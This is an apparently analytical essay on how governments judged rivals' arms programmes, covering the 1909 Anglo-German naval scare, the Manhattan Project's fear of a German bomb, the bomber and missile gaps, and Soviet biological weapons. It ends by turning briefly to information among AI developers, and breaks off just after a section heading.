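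Some officials under the incoming president, George H. W. Bush, suspected that Gorbachev was trying to divide the United States from allies such as West Germany. American intelligence revised its view of Soviet aims only in the middle of 1989, and its view of the military balance only late that year, after the first withdrawals. In October the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* compared what the Soviets had done with what they had promised. But an estimate issued in November, five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall, still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

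This is a qualified success for costly signals. The cuts coincided with a revolution in Eastern Europe, so nobody can tell how much the cuts alone changed American minds. If the National Security Archive (2008) is right, Bush's caution lost at least a year of dramatic arms reductions. Rosato, in a later book, argues that the two countries still mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage at the end of the Cold War. That may be true, but two rivals can still disarm once their suspicion has fallen far enough.

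### How leaders and intelligence services judge intentions

Yarhi-Milo wanted to know what evidence persuades governments. She studied more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials about three cases: British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter and in Reagan's second term. For each case, she checked whether beliefs about the rival changed when its forces or behaviour changed, and what evidence people cited for those beliefs.

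Leaders rarely based their judgments of intentions on weapons. In February 1978 Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a table that classified Soviet behaviour as benign, neutral or malignant and did not mention military capabilities. Leaders paid attention to actions but disagreed about what they meant. The invasion of Afghanistan convinced Carter that the Soviet Union was expansionist, while his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the invasion was mainly defensive. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw none of Gorbachev's concessions as evidence of peaceful aims.

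Personal meetings made a strong impression on leaders. Carter believed he had reached an understanding with Brezhnev in Vienna, and when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months later, he took it partly as a personal betrayal. In September 1938, Neville Chamberlain came away from meeting Hitler feeling that Hitler was a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Reagan came to see Gorbachev as a friend.

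Yarhi-Milo does not try to establish which of these judgments were correct. But Chamberlain was confident in his reading of Hitler and was disastrously wrong, so a leader's confidence after a meeting is poor evidence of what the other leader wants.

Intelligence services, by contrast, based their joint assessments mainly on the rival's military strength in all three cases, even when judging its political aims. American analysts in the 1980s treated Gorbachev's concessions as tactics and his weapons programmes as the better guide to his intentions. Yarhi-Milo argues that this happens because intelligence services spend most of their resources tracking weapons, then apply that expertise to judging intentions, for which they have no good method.

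### Reading aims from weapons

Weapons provide some evidence about aims. A state without landing craft is unlikely to be planning an invasion by sea next month, and in Kydd's spiral model a build-up somewhat raises the probability that a state is hostile. But frightened states build weapons too, so a government can count its rival's weapons precisely and still be very unsure why the rival wants them.

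The agencies under Carter agreed on roughly this method but reached different conclusions. Those that thought the Soviets were confident in their military power expected a more aggressive foreign policy, while those that rated Soviet forces lower thought Soviet aims were more moderate. Misjudging Soviet strength could therefore lead an agency to misjudge Soviet intentions. Yarhi-Milo notes that American intelligence overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defence spending in the 1980s, and that this contributed to its overestimate of Soviet hostility.

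The same habit can be falsely reassuring. The British Chiefs of Staff assumed that Germany would not risk war with Britain until it was militarily ready. In April 1938 they estimated that it would not be ready before January 1942, but war began in September 1939.

Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in the American estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project future Soviet forces, then used the projections to infer Soviet intentions. Suppose analysts think there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival is aggressive, and that it will build 1,000 missiles if it is and 400 if it is not. Their average forecast is 880. If colleagues treat 880 as an independent finding, they will become more certain that the rival is aggressive, because 880 is closer to 1,000 than to 400, even though they have no new evidence.

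## The Anglo-German naval race and the scare of 1909

Before the First World War, Germany set out the future size of its battle fleet in published laws. Britain therefore knew how many ships its main naval rival planned to build, but not how fast it was building them or how it intended to use them. In 1909, uncertainty about the pace of German building led Britain to double its own shipbuilding programme for the year.

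### Tirpitz's plan

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz took charge of the German Navy Office in 1897. The next year he persuaded the Reichstag, the German parliament, to pass a Navy Law that provided for 19 battleships, and a second law in 1900 raised the number to 38. He wanted a fleet that, even if smaller than Britain's, could sink enough British ships to leave even a victorious Britain unable to defend itself against other powers. He expected this risk to deter a British attack and make Britain readier to give way to Germany overseas.

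The obvious weakness of this plan, known as the risk theory, was that Britain could destroy the German fleet with few losses while it was still small. Britain had done something similar in 1807, when it bombarded Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet. Tirpitz therefore wanted Britain to stay calm while he built. But he also wanted the programme set in law, to make it harder for later parliaments to refuse the money.

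A British minister could read the German targets out in the Commons. Hansard (1910), the official record of Parliament, lists 38 battleships, 20 armoured cruisers, 38 small cruisers and 144 destroyers for 1920. The German law also showed the year each ship was due to be started, but not when a shipyard actually received the contract, when it began collecting steel and guns, or how long the ship would take to finish.

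The pace of shipbuilding mattered more after Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906. The ship was faster than earlier battleships and had ten 12-inch guns, where most of them had four. Britain's big lead in older ships began to lose its value. According to the historian Lawrence Sondhaus, governments started to count dreadnoughts much as they later counted nuclear warheads.

The table shows how many dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers each country started, grouped by the financial year whose programme included them. Shipyards laid a few of the keels shortly before or after that year.

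| Programme | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906–07 | 3 | 2 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 8, plus 2 for Australia and New Zealand | 4 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912–13 | 4, plus 1 that the Malay States paid for | 2 |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 |

The Liberal government that took office in Britain at the end of 1905 cut the planned building rate from four ships a year to three for two years, and then to two. Reginald McKenna, who became First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister for the navy) in 1908, later said that the government had hoped to lead other countries by example. Germany refused to discuss limits at the Hague peace conference of 1907, and in 1908 it amended its naval law to start building four ships a year.

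British restraint might have given Germany some evidence of British aims, but it was a weak signal. McKenna said in Hansard's *Shipbuilding naval policy* that Britain's superiority was so great that it could safely wait. In Kydd's terms, Britain risked too little by holding back for its restraint to be reassuring. Even proof of British goodwill would not have removed Tirpitz's reason to build, because he wanted influence over Britain as well as safety from it.

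### What the Admiralty heard in 1908

Matthew Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* traces the scare to reports from Berlin. In early August 1908 the departing British naval attaché, Philip Dumas, seems to have told Admiral Fisher, the head of the navy, that Germany was starting some of the next year's ships early. Dumas later said he had explained that the purpose was to keep shipyard workers employed during a slump. Ten days later Fisher passed a very similar report to McKenna.

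In October a Berlin newspaper reported that two shipyards had already received orders for battleships that were not due to be ordered until after 1 April 1909. Dumas's successor, Herbert Heath, confirmed the story and added that the yards were collecting materials. To check his reports, the Admiralty turned to Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer and now a senior manager at the arms maker Vickers. The Schichau yard in Danzig refused to let Dawson in, so he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw a large battleship already on the slip, weeks before the contract was due.

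Other reports concerned guns and armour. Heavy guns and their mountings took longer to make than hulls, so a country that stockpiled guns and mountings could finish its ships sooner. The Admiralty knew that Krupp, Germany's main supplier of heavy guns, had greatly enlarged its works at Essen. A visiting Argentine commission said that about a hundred large naval guns were nearly ready there. Dawson reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour, for the second half of 1909, about as much as the main British arms firms together used in a year.

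The Admiralty had expected Germany to have at most 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. It now thought 17 likely and 21 possible.

### Four ships plus four

McKenna asked the cabinet for six new ships and then for eight. David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Winston Churchill, then in charge of trade, wanted four. The admirals on the Board of Admiralty threatened to resign. The cabinet finally agreed to build four ships and to ask for power to order four more if German building required it.

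McKenna presented this compromise to the Commons on 16 March 1909. He admitted that "we do not know, as we thought we did, the rate" of German construction (Hansard, 1909). He said Germany could have 17 ships by April 1912 if it sped up further, and would otherwise have them by that autumn. Britain would have 16, or 20 with the extra four.

The speech shook many Labour members and supporters of disarmament who had meant to vote against the increase, according to a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. The Spectator (1909) found the government's forecasts too "confused" and "tentative" to discuss. The Conservative opposition took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait."

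The forecasts proved wrong by around a year or more:

| German ships in service | Forecast in March 1909 | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Autumn 1910 | September 1911 |
| 13 | During 1911 | October 1912 |
| 17 | Between April and autumn 1912 | August 1913 |

Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912. Several of the eight British ships were also late and joined the fleet later that year.

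Germany had offered a better forecast at the time. A question in Hansard (1909) cites its declaration that it would not speed up its programme and would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912. The second claim was almost exactly right. But at the end of March Tirpitz had to admit that he had promised contracts to two yards the previous autumn, which he had always denied. He said he had wanted a better price and did not expect the ships any earlier. Seligmann quotes Fisher's response that "we must have a large margin against lying!" The accurate forecast therefore did little good, because it came from Tirpitz, whom the Admiralty had just caught in a false statement about when he had ordered the ships.

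In July the government confirmed the second four ships. McKenna now also cited Italy and Austria-Hungary, which had each announced four dreadnoughts. He told the Commons that Germany's only possible reason for starting a ship early was to finish it early. Dumas had apparently given the Admiralty a different and largely correct reason the year before.

### What the truth about the pace was worth

Britain's choice in 1909 depended on how many dreadnoughts Germany would have in April 1912, which nobody in London knew. The next table shows Britain's expected lead at that date, assuming British ships were finished on the Admiralty's timetable.

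| German ships | Britain builds four | Britain builds eight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the true figure) | +6 | +10 |
| 13 | +3 | +7 |
| 17 | −1 | +3 |
| 21 | −5 | −1 |

The extra four ships would cost Britain a little under £2 million each, and that money would be wasted if they turned out to be unnecessary. But if Britain did not build them and Germany did reach 17, Britain could not make up the shortfall for about two years. A cautious government could therefore reasonably order them even if it thought 17 was unlikely.

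But the true building times would have allowed Britain to wait. McKenna reckoned that Britain took two years to build a large ship. The Admiralty thought Germany could now do it in little more than two years, but Seligmann finds that German yards still took 36 to 40 months. They lost time to design changes, late inspections and late armour deliveries from a monopoly supplier. Britain could therefore have waited a year after Germany laid down a ship, then laid down its own and finished no later. The scare depended on the belief that Britain had lost this advantage.

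Knowing the truth would probably have delayed the four extra ships, but it's less clear that Britain would have saved much money in the long run. German law still provided for four new ships a year until 1911–12. McKenna argued in July that if Britain went on building no more than Germany, its superiority would disappear in 10 or 15 years, which was true however long each ship took to build.

Later events support his view. Once Germany began to supply completion dates, the estimates improved. In Hansard's *German Navy*, McKenna no longer expected 17 German ships before the spring of 1913, or 21 before the spring of 1914. Britain never again ordered eight ships in a year, but it kept ordering four or five. Its navy budget had risen from £35.1 million to £40.6 million in 1910–11, according to Hansard (1910).

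### Sound intelligence or a panic?

The reports of early contracts were true, which Huntington leaves out when he says that later revelations proved the fear groundless. Lloyd George called the evidence "contractors' gossip", and historians often followed him. Seligmann cites A. J. A. Morris, who thought the fears rested on "assumption and suspicion", and Nicholas Lambert, who argues that the Admiralty generally exploited the German threat to win larger budgets.

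Seligmann replies that Tirpitz's admission confirms the main reports. He also thinks the Admiralty believed them. McKenna had made his name by cutting spending and risked his career by asking for more. One of the admirals gave the same figures of 17 and 21 in a private letter to a colleague, whom he had no reason to deceive. An internal navy document still treated the early contracts as fact in 1913, long after the scare had stopped being politically useful.

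This is a good case that the Admiralty was sincere, but it may still have misjudged the evidence. When a member asked who would answer for the "costly blunder", McKenna replied that his statements of fact had been "strictly accurate" and that only his inference from them was in doubt (Hansard (1911)). Another member asked whether the inference would be right this time. In 1912 Churchill, McKenna's successor, told the Commons that McKenna had been speaking of how fast Germany could build, not how fast it was building (Hansard (1912)).

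The Admiralty had excellent information about German factories but very little about German delays. Visitors could see new workshops but not late inspections or arguments over armour. Seligmann calls the resulting error understandable. He adds that the Admiralty consistently put the worst interpretation on its news, and suggests that it probably did so out of prudence.

He dismisses the arms makers too easily. The Admiralty distrusted H. H. Mulliner, the manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, because his firm would profit from new orders, and one officer asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". Yet it relied on Dawson, whose firm stood to profit in the same way and later built one of the four extra ships. Dawson was right about the keel in Danzig, and the attachés' reports did not depend on him. But a supplier had much more reason to pass on signs that Germany was building quickly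 than to look for signs of delay.

Party politics best explains why the government ordered the second four ships in July 1909. It had described them as a precaution in case Germany reached 17 in 1912, but the opposition and much of the press were demanding all eight, which made it difficult for ministers to keep a promise to build only if necessary. In Hansard (1911), the Liberal member Robert Harcourt asked why the government had ordered the ships if the Admiralty accepted Germany's figure of 13. McKenna said the answer was too long for question time.

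### Talks on exchanging information

In the spring of 1909 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, suggested a way to remove such doubts. Each navy would tell the other how its large ships were progressing and let the other's attaché visit the yards to check. Germany did not take up the offer.

Visits would have calmed the British by showing that German yards were slow, and would also have shown Britain how long it could safely delay its own orders. Britain built faster, so it could use such information better than Germany could. Formally equal openness would therefore have helped Britain more, a milder form of the problem that Coe and Vaynman find in arms control.

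Britain tried again in August 1910 with a broader proposal, under which Germany would add nothing to its Navy Law, the two countries might slow their shipbuilding, and attachés would verify the figures. The new German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, accepted an exchange of information in principle but wanted a political agreement as well. Britain feared it would lose the friendship of France and Russia if it made any promise of neutrality.

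In 1911 the two governments argued over how to exchange their naval plans. Germany wanted both to hand over their plans simultaneously and keep to them for the year, so that Britain could not wait for the German figures and exceed them. Britain wanted to remain free to change its plans in response to other countries. They had not reached an agreement when the Moroccan crisis that summer damaged relations, and a new German naval bill then made the talks irrelevant.

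Britain still received some information from Germany. In March 1910 McKenna gave the Commons official German completion dates for six ships, from June 1911 to April 1912 (Hansard (1910)). None of the six entered service earlier than Germany had said. McKenna could not say when Germany had ordered or begun its later ships, because Germany had not told him. Order and start dates had caused the trouble in 1908, and they would have given Britain the earliest warning of any real acceleration.

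A formal exchange of information might well have prevented another scare, but it could not have ended the race, because most of the ships Britain was responding to were already set out in a published German law.

### The Haldane mission and the building holiday

In February 1912 the British war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a settlement. Germany was preparing a law that would add three battleships to its naval programme. The Germans offered to spread these ships over more years if Britain promised to stay neutral in a war that Germany had not started. Britain would only promise not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany.

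Haldane also brought home a copy of the bill, which the Kaiser had given him. When the Admiralty studied the bill, it worried less about the three ships than about the extra crews, which would keep a much larger part of the German fleet ready for war all year round. Accurate information from the top of the German government made agreement harder, because Britain had underestimated the bill and the talks had stayed friendly partly because it did not know the details.

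Britain and Germany disagreed over neutrality because their aims conflicted, not because either misunderstood the other. Germany wanted to be sure that Britain would not help France, and Britain was unwilling to let Germany defeat France and dominate Europe. If each government had read the other's private papers, it would have found much the same demands as the other's diplomats were making.

Churchill, now First Lord of the Admiralty, tried making Britain's building plans public. In March 1912 he told Parliament that Britain would keep 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany as long as Germany followed its existing naval law, and would build two ships for every one that Germany added. He also proposed a "holiday" in 1913, in which Britain would not start its five planned ships if Germany did not start its three.

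By the counts in the first table, Britain and its empire had started 37 ships to Germany's 23 by the end of the 1912–13 programme, a ratio of 1.61. A year later the totals were 42 and 26, a ratio of 1.62. A building holiday that year would have meant eight fewer ships and left the ratio almost unchanged.

Each side knew exactly what the other would build in 1913, so a lack of information does not explain why the offer failed. The Kaiser replied that such arrangements were possible only between allies. German officials worried about unemployment in the shipyards, and Tirpitz did not want to interrupt a programme whose strength lay in its regular timetable. Churchill repeated the offer in 1913 without success.

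The race was easing by then for other reasons. The German timetable already provided for fewer new ships after 1911–12, and Germany was spending more on its army to meet France and Russia. In February 1913 Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that he could accept a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones. Churchill's open statement of how Britain would respond may have helped, since it left Germany little hope of catching up. If so, accurate information calmed the race by showing British determination rather than goodwill.

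### Was the rivalry a misunderstanding?

The argument that the race was a misunderstanding starts from the fact that each side feared an attack the other did not intend. Much of the British public expected invasion, but German leaders had no serious plan for one. Many Germans feared a surprise British attack on their fleet, like the one on the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. Fisher did suggest such an attack to King Edward VII, but the king rejected the idea and no British government adopted it. Each navy then took the other's precautions as a threat, as in the spiral model. Paul Metternich, the German ambassador in London, repeatedly told Berlin that its fleet was the main cause of British hostility. The Kaiser dismissed his warnings, and Metternich lost his post in 1912.

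Tirpitz's private papers suggest the opposite. In a secret memorandum of June 1897, he named Britain as Germany's most dangerous enemy at sea and called for a fleet that could fight at its best "between Heligoland and the Thames". That meant short-range battleships, which were of little use for protecting German colonies or distant trade. He intended the fleet to limit Britain's freedom to act, though he may never have intended to start a war with it. This supports Jervis's view that British leaders had understood the fleet's purpose.

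This evidence seems stronger because it concerns the fleet's purpose and not just the public mood. The truth about German aims would have calmed those who expected an invasion, but it would not have persuaded a well-informed British government to stop building, since the risk theory could work only if Britain let its margin of safety shrink.

Some British officials thought they did not need to know Germany's aims. In January 1907 Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office argued that Britain did not have to decide whether Germany was seeking to dominate Europe and the seas or expanding without a clear plan, because a Germany that grew strong enough by accident would be just as dangerous as one that had planned it. If officials reasoned this way, any new report about German shipyards could speed up the race, but evidence of peaceful intentions could do little to slow it.

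## False alarms about German and Soviet weapons, and what happened when the truth came

In 1909 the British Admiralty overestimated how fast Germany was building battleships. American officials later made larger mistakes. In the 1940s they raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which had given up serious work on one, and in the 1950s they hurried to match Soviet bombers and missiles that mostly did not exist. They learned the truth in each case but seldom stopped because of it.

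### The German bomb

German chemists were the first to split uranium atoms, and many of the scientists who pressed for an American bomb were refugees who feared that Hitler would get one first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led atomic research at the University of Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. He assumed that German scientists knew as much as he did, but had no intelligence from Germany.

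They did know about as much. But in the same month German leaders decided against a crash programme, because they thought a bomb would come too late to affect the war and would take labour and materials from other weapons. They also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. Both sides understood the science but misjudged what the other would do with it. The United States went ahead with the Manhattan Project, which by 1944 took 0.4 per cent of American GDP, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

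American officials learned the truth slowly. A committee report from August 1943, which Makhijani cites, still suggested that Germany might have a usable bomb first if the war dragged on. By the end of that year, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was not serious. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that a lack of evidence for a German bomb did not prove there was none. In November 1944, an American team searching captured laboratories and papers concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one.

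Some scientists had guessed as much from their own work on the bomb. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat reached the Los Alamos laboratory early in 1944 and saw at once that building a bomb took an enormous effort. In a later interview, quoted in a reader's comment under *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012), he said this had convinced him that Germany was unlikely to manage it. He stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut.

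Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944, once he heard that Germany had abandoned its project. The head of intelligence there forbade him to tell colleagues why. *Rotblat Account* gives several reasons why others stayed. Some wanted to see whether their calculations were right, some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

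Rotblat may not have left purely for reasons of conscience. Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, believes the British partly pushed him out, because Groves distrusted foreign scientists who might carry secrets home and Rotblat had kept his Polish nationality. If Brown is right, there is even less reason to think that the truth about Germany changed anyone's behaviour in 1944.

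The truth about Germany's bomb program might have mattered more at the start. Albert Einstein, who signed a 1939 letter urging President Roosevelt to act, told Newsweek in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about Germany led the United States to put speed before safety. They cite Edward Teller's fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which his colleagues calculated was very unlikely. But the first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain why the United States went ahead with it.

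### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955 American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bisons, the new Soviet long-range bombers. US Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had about twice as many. The following year American intelligence forecast that within four or five years the Soviets would have 500 bombers able to reach the United States.

The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection the CIA published. Air Force analysts estimated the floor space of the Moscow factory from wartime German photographs. They assumed that it worked two shifts, that its workers would get faster, and that the Soviets would build a second factory. They also believed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American forces and cities, which by American calculations would take about 500 bombers.

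CIA economists who were used to reading serial numbers on Soviet goods noticed a pattern in photographs of the bombers. The tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings showed when each bomber was made, and the dates left no time for the factory to have built bombers with the missing numbers. The factory was therefore building bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed batches of ten.

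The U-2 spy plane began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, but Kaplan writes that the tail numbers were mainly what exposed the error. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. The dispute ended only after the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. Forecasters then abandoned their bomber predictions, and in November they predicted 500 missiles instead. The CIA had corrected the bomber count, but hardly anyone had changed their mind about what the Soviet Union wanted.

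### The missile gap

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the new fear. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of intercontinental missiles, and in June a CIA paper accepted this as fact. The table compares American forecasts from February 1960 with the number of Soviet launchers that analysts later established.

| Middle of | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
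|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Main forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

By the summer of 1958, the CIA knew of only six Soviet tests of intercontinental missiles, which was evidence against the forecasts. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made America's Atlas missile, pointed out that a missile needed about 20 tests before anyone could rely on it. Six tests were too few for the hundreds of missiles in the forecasts, so Lanphier concluded that the CIA was missing tests. The CIA looked for more, found none, and slowly began to doubt the forecasts.

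The forecasts also followed each service's interests. In August 1960 the Air Force, which wanted a large missile force of its own, predicted that the Soviets would have 700 missiles by mid-1963. The CIA predicted 400, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, predicted 200. The Army and Navy were closest to the truth, but their rivals discounted their estimate because the two services had an obvious motive to keep it low.

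American intelligence had to prove that suspected Soviet launch sites did not exist. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 of them and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam. The U.S. Department of Defense notes that this contradicted the official forecast. The Air Force replied that large areas remained unseen, and some officers in its bomber command insisted that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and monasteries.

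A search that finds no missile bases should reassure a government less if it thinks its rival would cluster or disguise them. Suppose a rival has 20 bases scattered at random, and a search covers half the country. The chance of missing all of them is about one in a million. If the rival has put them all in one region, the chance is one half. If it has disguised them perfectly, any search will miss them, so an analyst who assumes perfect disguise has no reason to revise the estimate.

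Satellites settled the question by covering far more ground. The first successful mission, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Even so, the main American estimate in June was 50 to 100 missiles. In September it fell to between 10 and 25 launchers. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the United States had 40 missiles in 1961 and the Soviet Union 4, but the Soviet figure comes from later analysis, so nobody in Washington could have been sure of it then.

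By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles. The false alarm had helped to launch about a dozen weapons programmes at once, and they soon no longer depended on any one estimate. The truth may still have kept the force smaller, since Kaplan says the Air Force had wanted several thousand missiles. American planners also had reason to expect the Soviet force to grow. Penkovsky himself warned that it would, and the number of Soviet launchers rose from 4 to 91 in two years.

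### Telling Khrushchev that Washington knew

The Kennedy administration decided to make the truth public. On 21 October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, gave a speech that both Kennedy and the State Department had approved, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*. He dismissed Soviet boasts and said that an enemy attack would be "an act of self-destruction", as quoted in Realtime1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman*. Gilpatric later told the broadcaster WGBH that the administration wanted to reassure its allies and to show Khrushchev that it did not feel weak after the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba that April.

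A year later the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy later put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even. Some accounts link the crisis to the failure of Khrushchev's bluff. While Americans believed in the missile gap, he could get some of the benefits of a large missile force without paying for it. Once they stopped believing in it, he needed real missiles quickly. He had few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, but plenty of shorter-range ones that could reach it from Cuba. On this view, he behaved like the bitter laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which gambles on an inferior option because it expects to lose by waiting.

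Khrushchev already knew he was behind, because he knew how many missiles he had. He and every other government learned from Gilpatric's speech that the Americans knew it too. Any harm from the speech came from making this information public, but it was already partly public. The columnist Joseph Alsop had published the main findings of the September estimate four days after its completion, nearly a month before the speech.

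The argument is plausible, but the timing is weak evidence for it. Khrushchev said he wanted to protect Cuba from another invasion, and the American missiles in Turkey were a further grievance. The American lead would also have worried him even if Washington had kept quiet about it, especially as it was growing. The speech may have made the gamble more attractive, but he might have taken it anyway.

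Keeping quiet about the new estimate would also have been risky. Bird and Bird argue that the estimate exposed Khrushchev's deception just as the Berlin crisis was reaching its peak. If he had thought Americans still believed in his missiles, he might have pushed harder there. But Khrushchev had withdrawn his deadline for a German peace treaty four days before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech itself cannot have caused that concession.

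### Sputnik and the Soviet biological weapons programme

Sputnik demonstrated a real Soviet capability, and anyone with a suitable radio could check it. The United States and the Soviet Union already had satellite programmes, but President Eisenhower had not treated the American one as urgent. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he gave it priority after Sputnik, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later. Sputnik also led Congress and the administration to spend more on science education and missiles.

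Americans drew a false conclusion from this accurate information. They treated evidence of what Soviet engineers could do as evidence of what the Soviet government would choose to build. The rocket that launched Sputnik was an excellent space launcher but a poor weapon, because its fuel could not stay in it for long and it needed a huge amount of equipment on the ground. Its continued tests nevertheless persuaded American analysts that the Soviets would build it in large numbers. The Soviets eventually deployed it at only one operational site.

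A true announcement about biological weapons failed to restrain the Soviet Union because Soviet officials did not believe it. President Nixon said in November 1969 that the United States would give up its biological weapons, and it destroyed them. Soviet officials thought the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention, which both countries signed in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme into the largest in history.

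The treaty provided no inspections that might have corrected the mistake. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. (Emery-Xu and colleagues date the accident to 1982.) It is hard to know how far the false belief kept the programme going. Thousands of people owed their jobs and influence to the programme, which gave them good reason to tell their leaders that the Americans were cheating. If inspections had shown otherwise, they might have looked for another justification.

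### Do the cases fit the model?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model of technology races with four historical cases. They sort the cases by whether capabilities were private or public, and by how far the laggard was behind a capable leader.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private** | South African nuclear weapons: low risk | Missile race: high risk |
| **Public** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

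The space race fits the model best, because a public demonstration revealed that two rivals were close and the one behind sped up. But the model is about cutting safety in ways that risk a disaster for everyone, and a failed satellite launch threatens very few people. The case therefore supports the model's prediction about effort more than its prediction about safety.

The missile race fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' model poorly. They argue that the United States raced because it thought it was behind, and that it might not have done so if the Soviet Union had backed up its claims. But the Soviet Union had nothing to back them up with. States in the model may be uncertain, but they are not systematically wrong, whereas the United States believed it was behind when it was ahead. It also kept building after learning it was ahead. The Soviet Union held back at first because its early missile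 was so impractical.

The missile race also differed from a patent race because a state that comes second with nuclear missiles can still deter an attack, while a company that comes second to a patent may get nothing. The United States therefore had a reason to keep building however far behind it believed it was. Khrushchev seems not to have considered this when he exaggerated his lead.

South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit secrecy with preventing a race. That may be partly right, since neighbours cannot respond to a weapon they don't know about. But no neighbour had a nuclear programme nearly level with South Africa's, and the two superpowers were thousands of weapons ahead, so it is hard to identify a rival close enough to race.

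The argument about the Non-Proliferation Treaty is that states such as Argentina and Brazil held back from building nuclear weapons because they could see that they were too far behind to win a race. But most such states were not competing with the nuclear powers. The treaty also offered them civilian technology, and they risked punishment if they built weapons. Either could explain their restraint, even if the gap played no part. Argentina and Brazil also both stayed outside the treaty until the 1990s.

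### Why late truth changed so little

Part of the reason programmes continued is that the truth often arrived after most of the money had been spent. Suppose a weapon costs 10 to develop and is worth 15 to a government if its rival is building one, but 6 if it is not. A government that knows its rival is not building one will not start. If it finds out after spending 5, it will carry on, because finishing costs only another 5 and the weapon is still worth 6. In this example, the truth can stop the programme only if it arrives before the government has spent 4.

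Disproving one justification for a weapons programme may make little difference if the programme has acquired others. By the time Groves accepted that Germany had no bomb, the United States was planning to use its own against Japan. Rotblat recalls Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

Secrecy kept corrections from people who might have acted on them. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, stopped receiving the full national intelligence estimates after 1958, just before forecasts of Soviet missile numbers began to fall. Its strategists tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles and thought they were being cautious. They did not know that the Army and Navy expected the Soviets to have only 50 by mid-1961.

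One argument, addressed to people who work on AI, is that these cases show scientists should make sure a rival is really racing before they call for a crash programme or join one. Scientists have some power to insist on this check, because such a programme needs them. In the example, if the government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival is building the weapon, going ahead brings an average gain of 1.4. If it can check first and build only when the rival is building, the average gain is 3.

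But if matching the rival is worth 100 instead of 15, as it might have seemed to people facing Hitler, building is the better choice whenever the chance of a German bomb is above about 4 per cent. A check would then change the decision only if it made the government almost certain that there would be no German bomb. No source available in 1942 could have done that. Groves was still demanding better proof in 1944, after British intelligence had reached the right answer.

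This calculation includes only one government's gains and losses. It leaves out the harm of bringing a dangerous weapon into the world sooner, which is the main concern of those who urge scientists to check. Including that harm would raise the 4 per cent threshold, but a government that believes it is racing Hitler may not include it.

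## What AI developers and governments now know about each other

An AI company can learn much of what a rival's latest model can do by paying to use it, whereas American officials in the 1950s had to guess how many missiles the Soviet Union had. AI developers also publish test results with new models, and outside groups run their own tests. Large data centres and chip orders are hard to hide.

### How close the leading developers are

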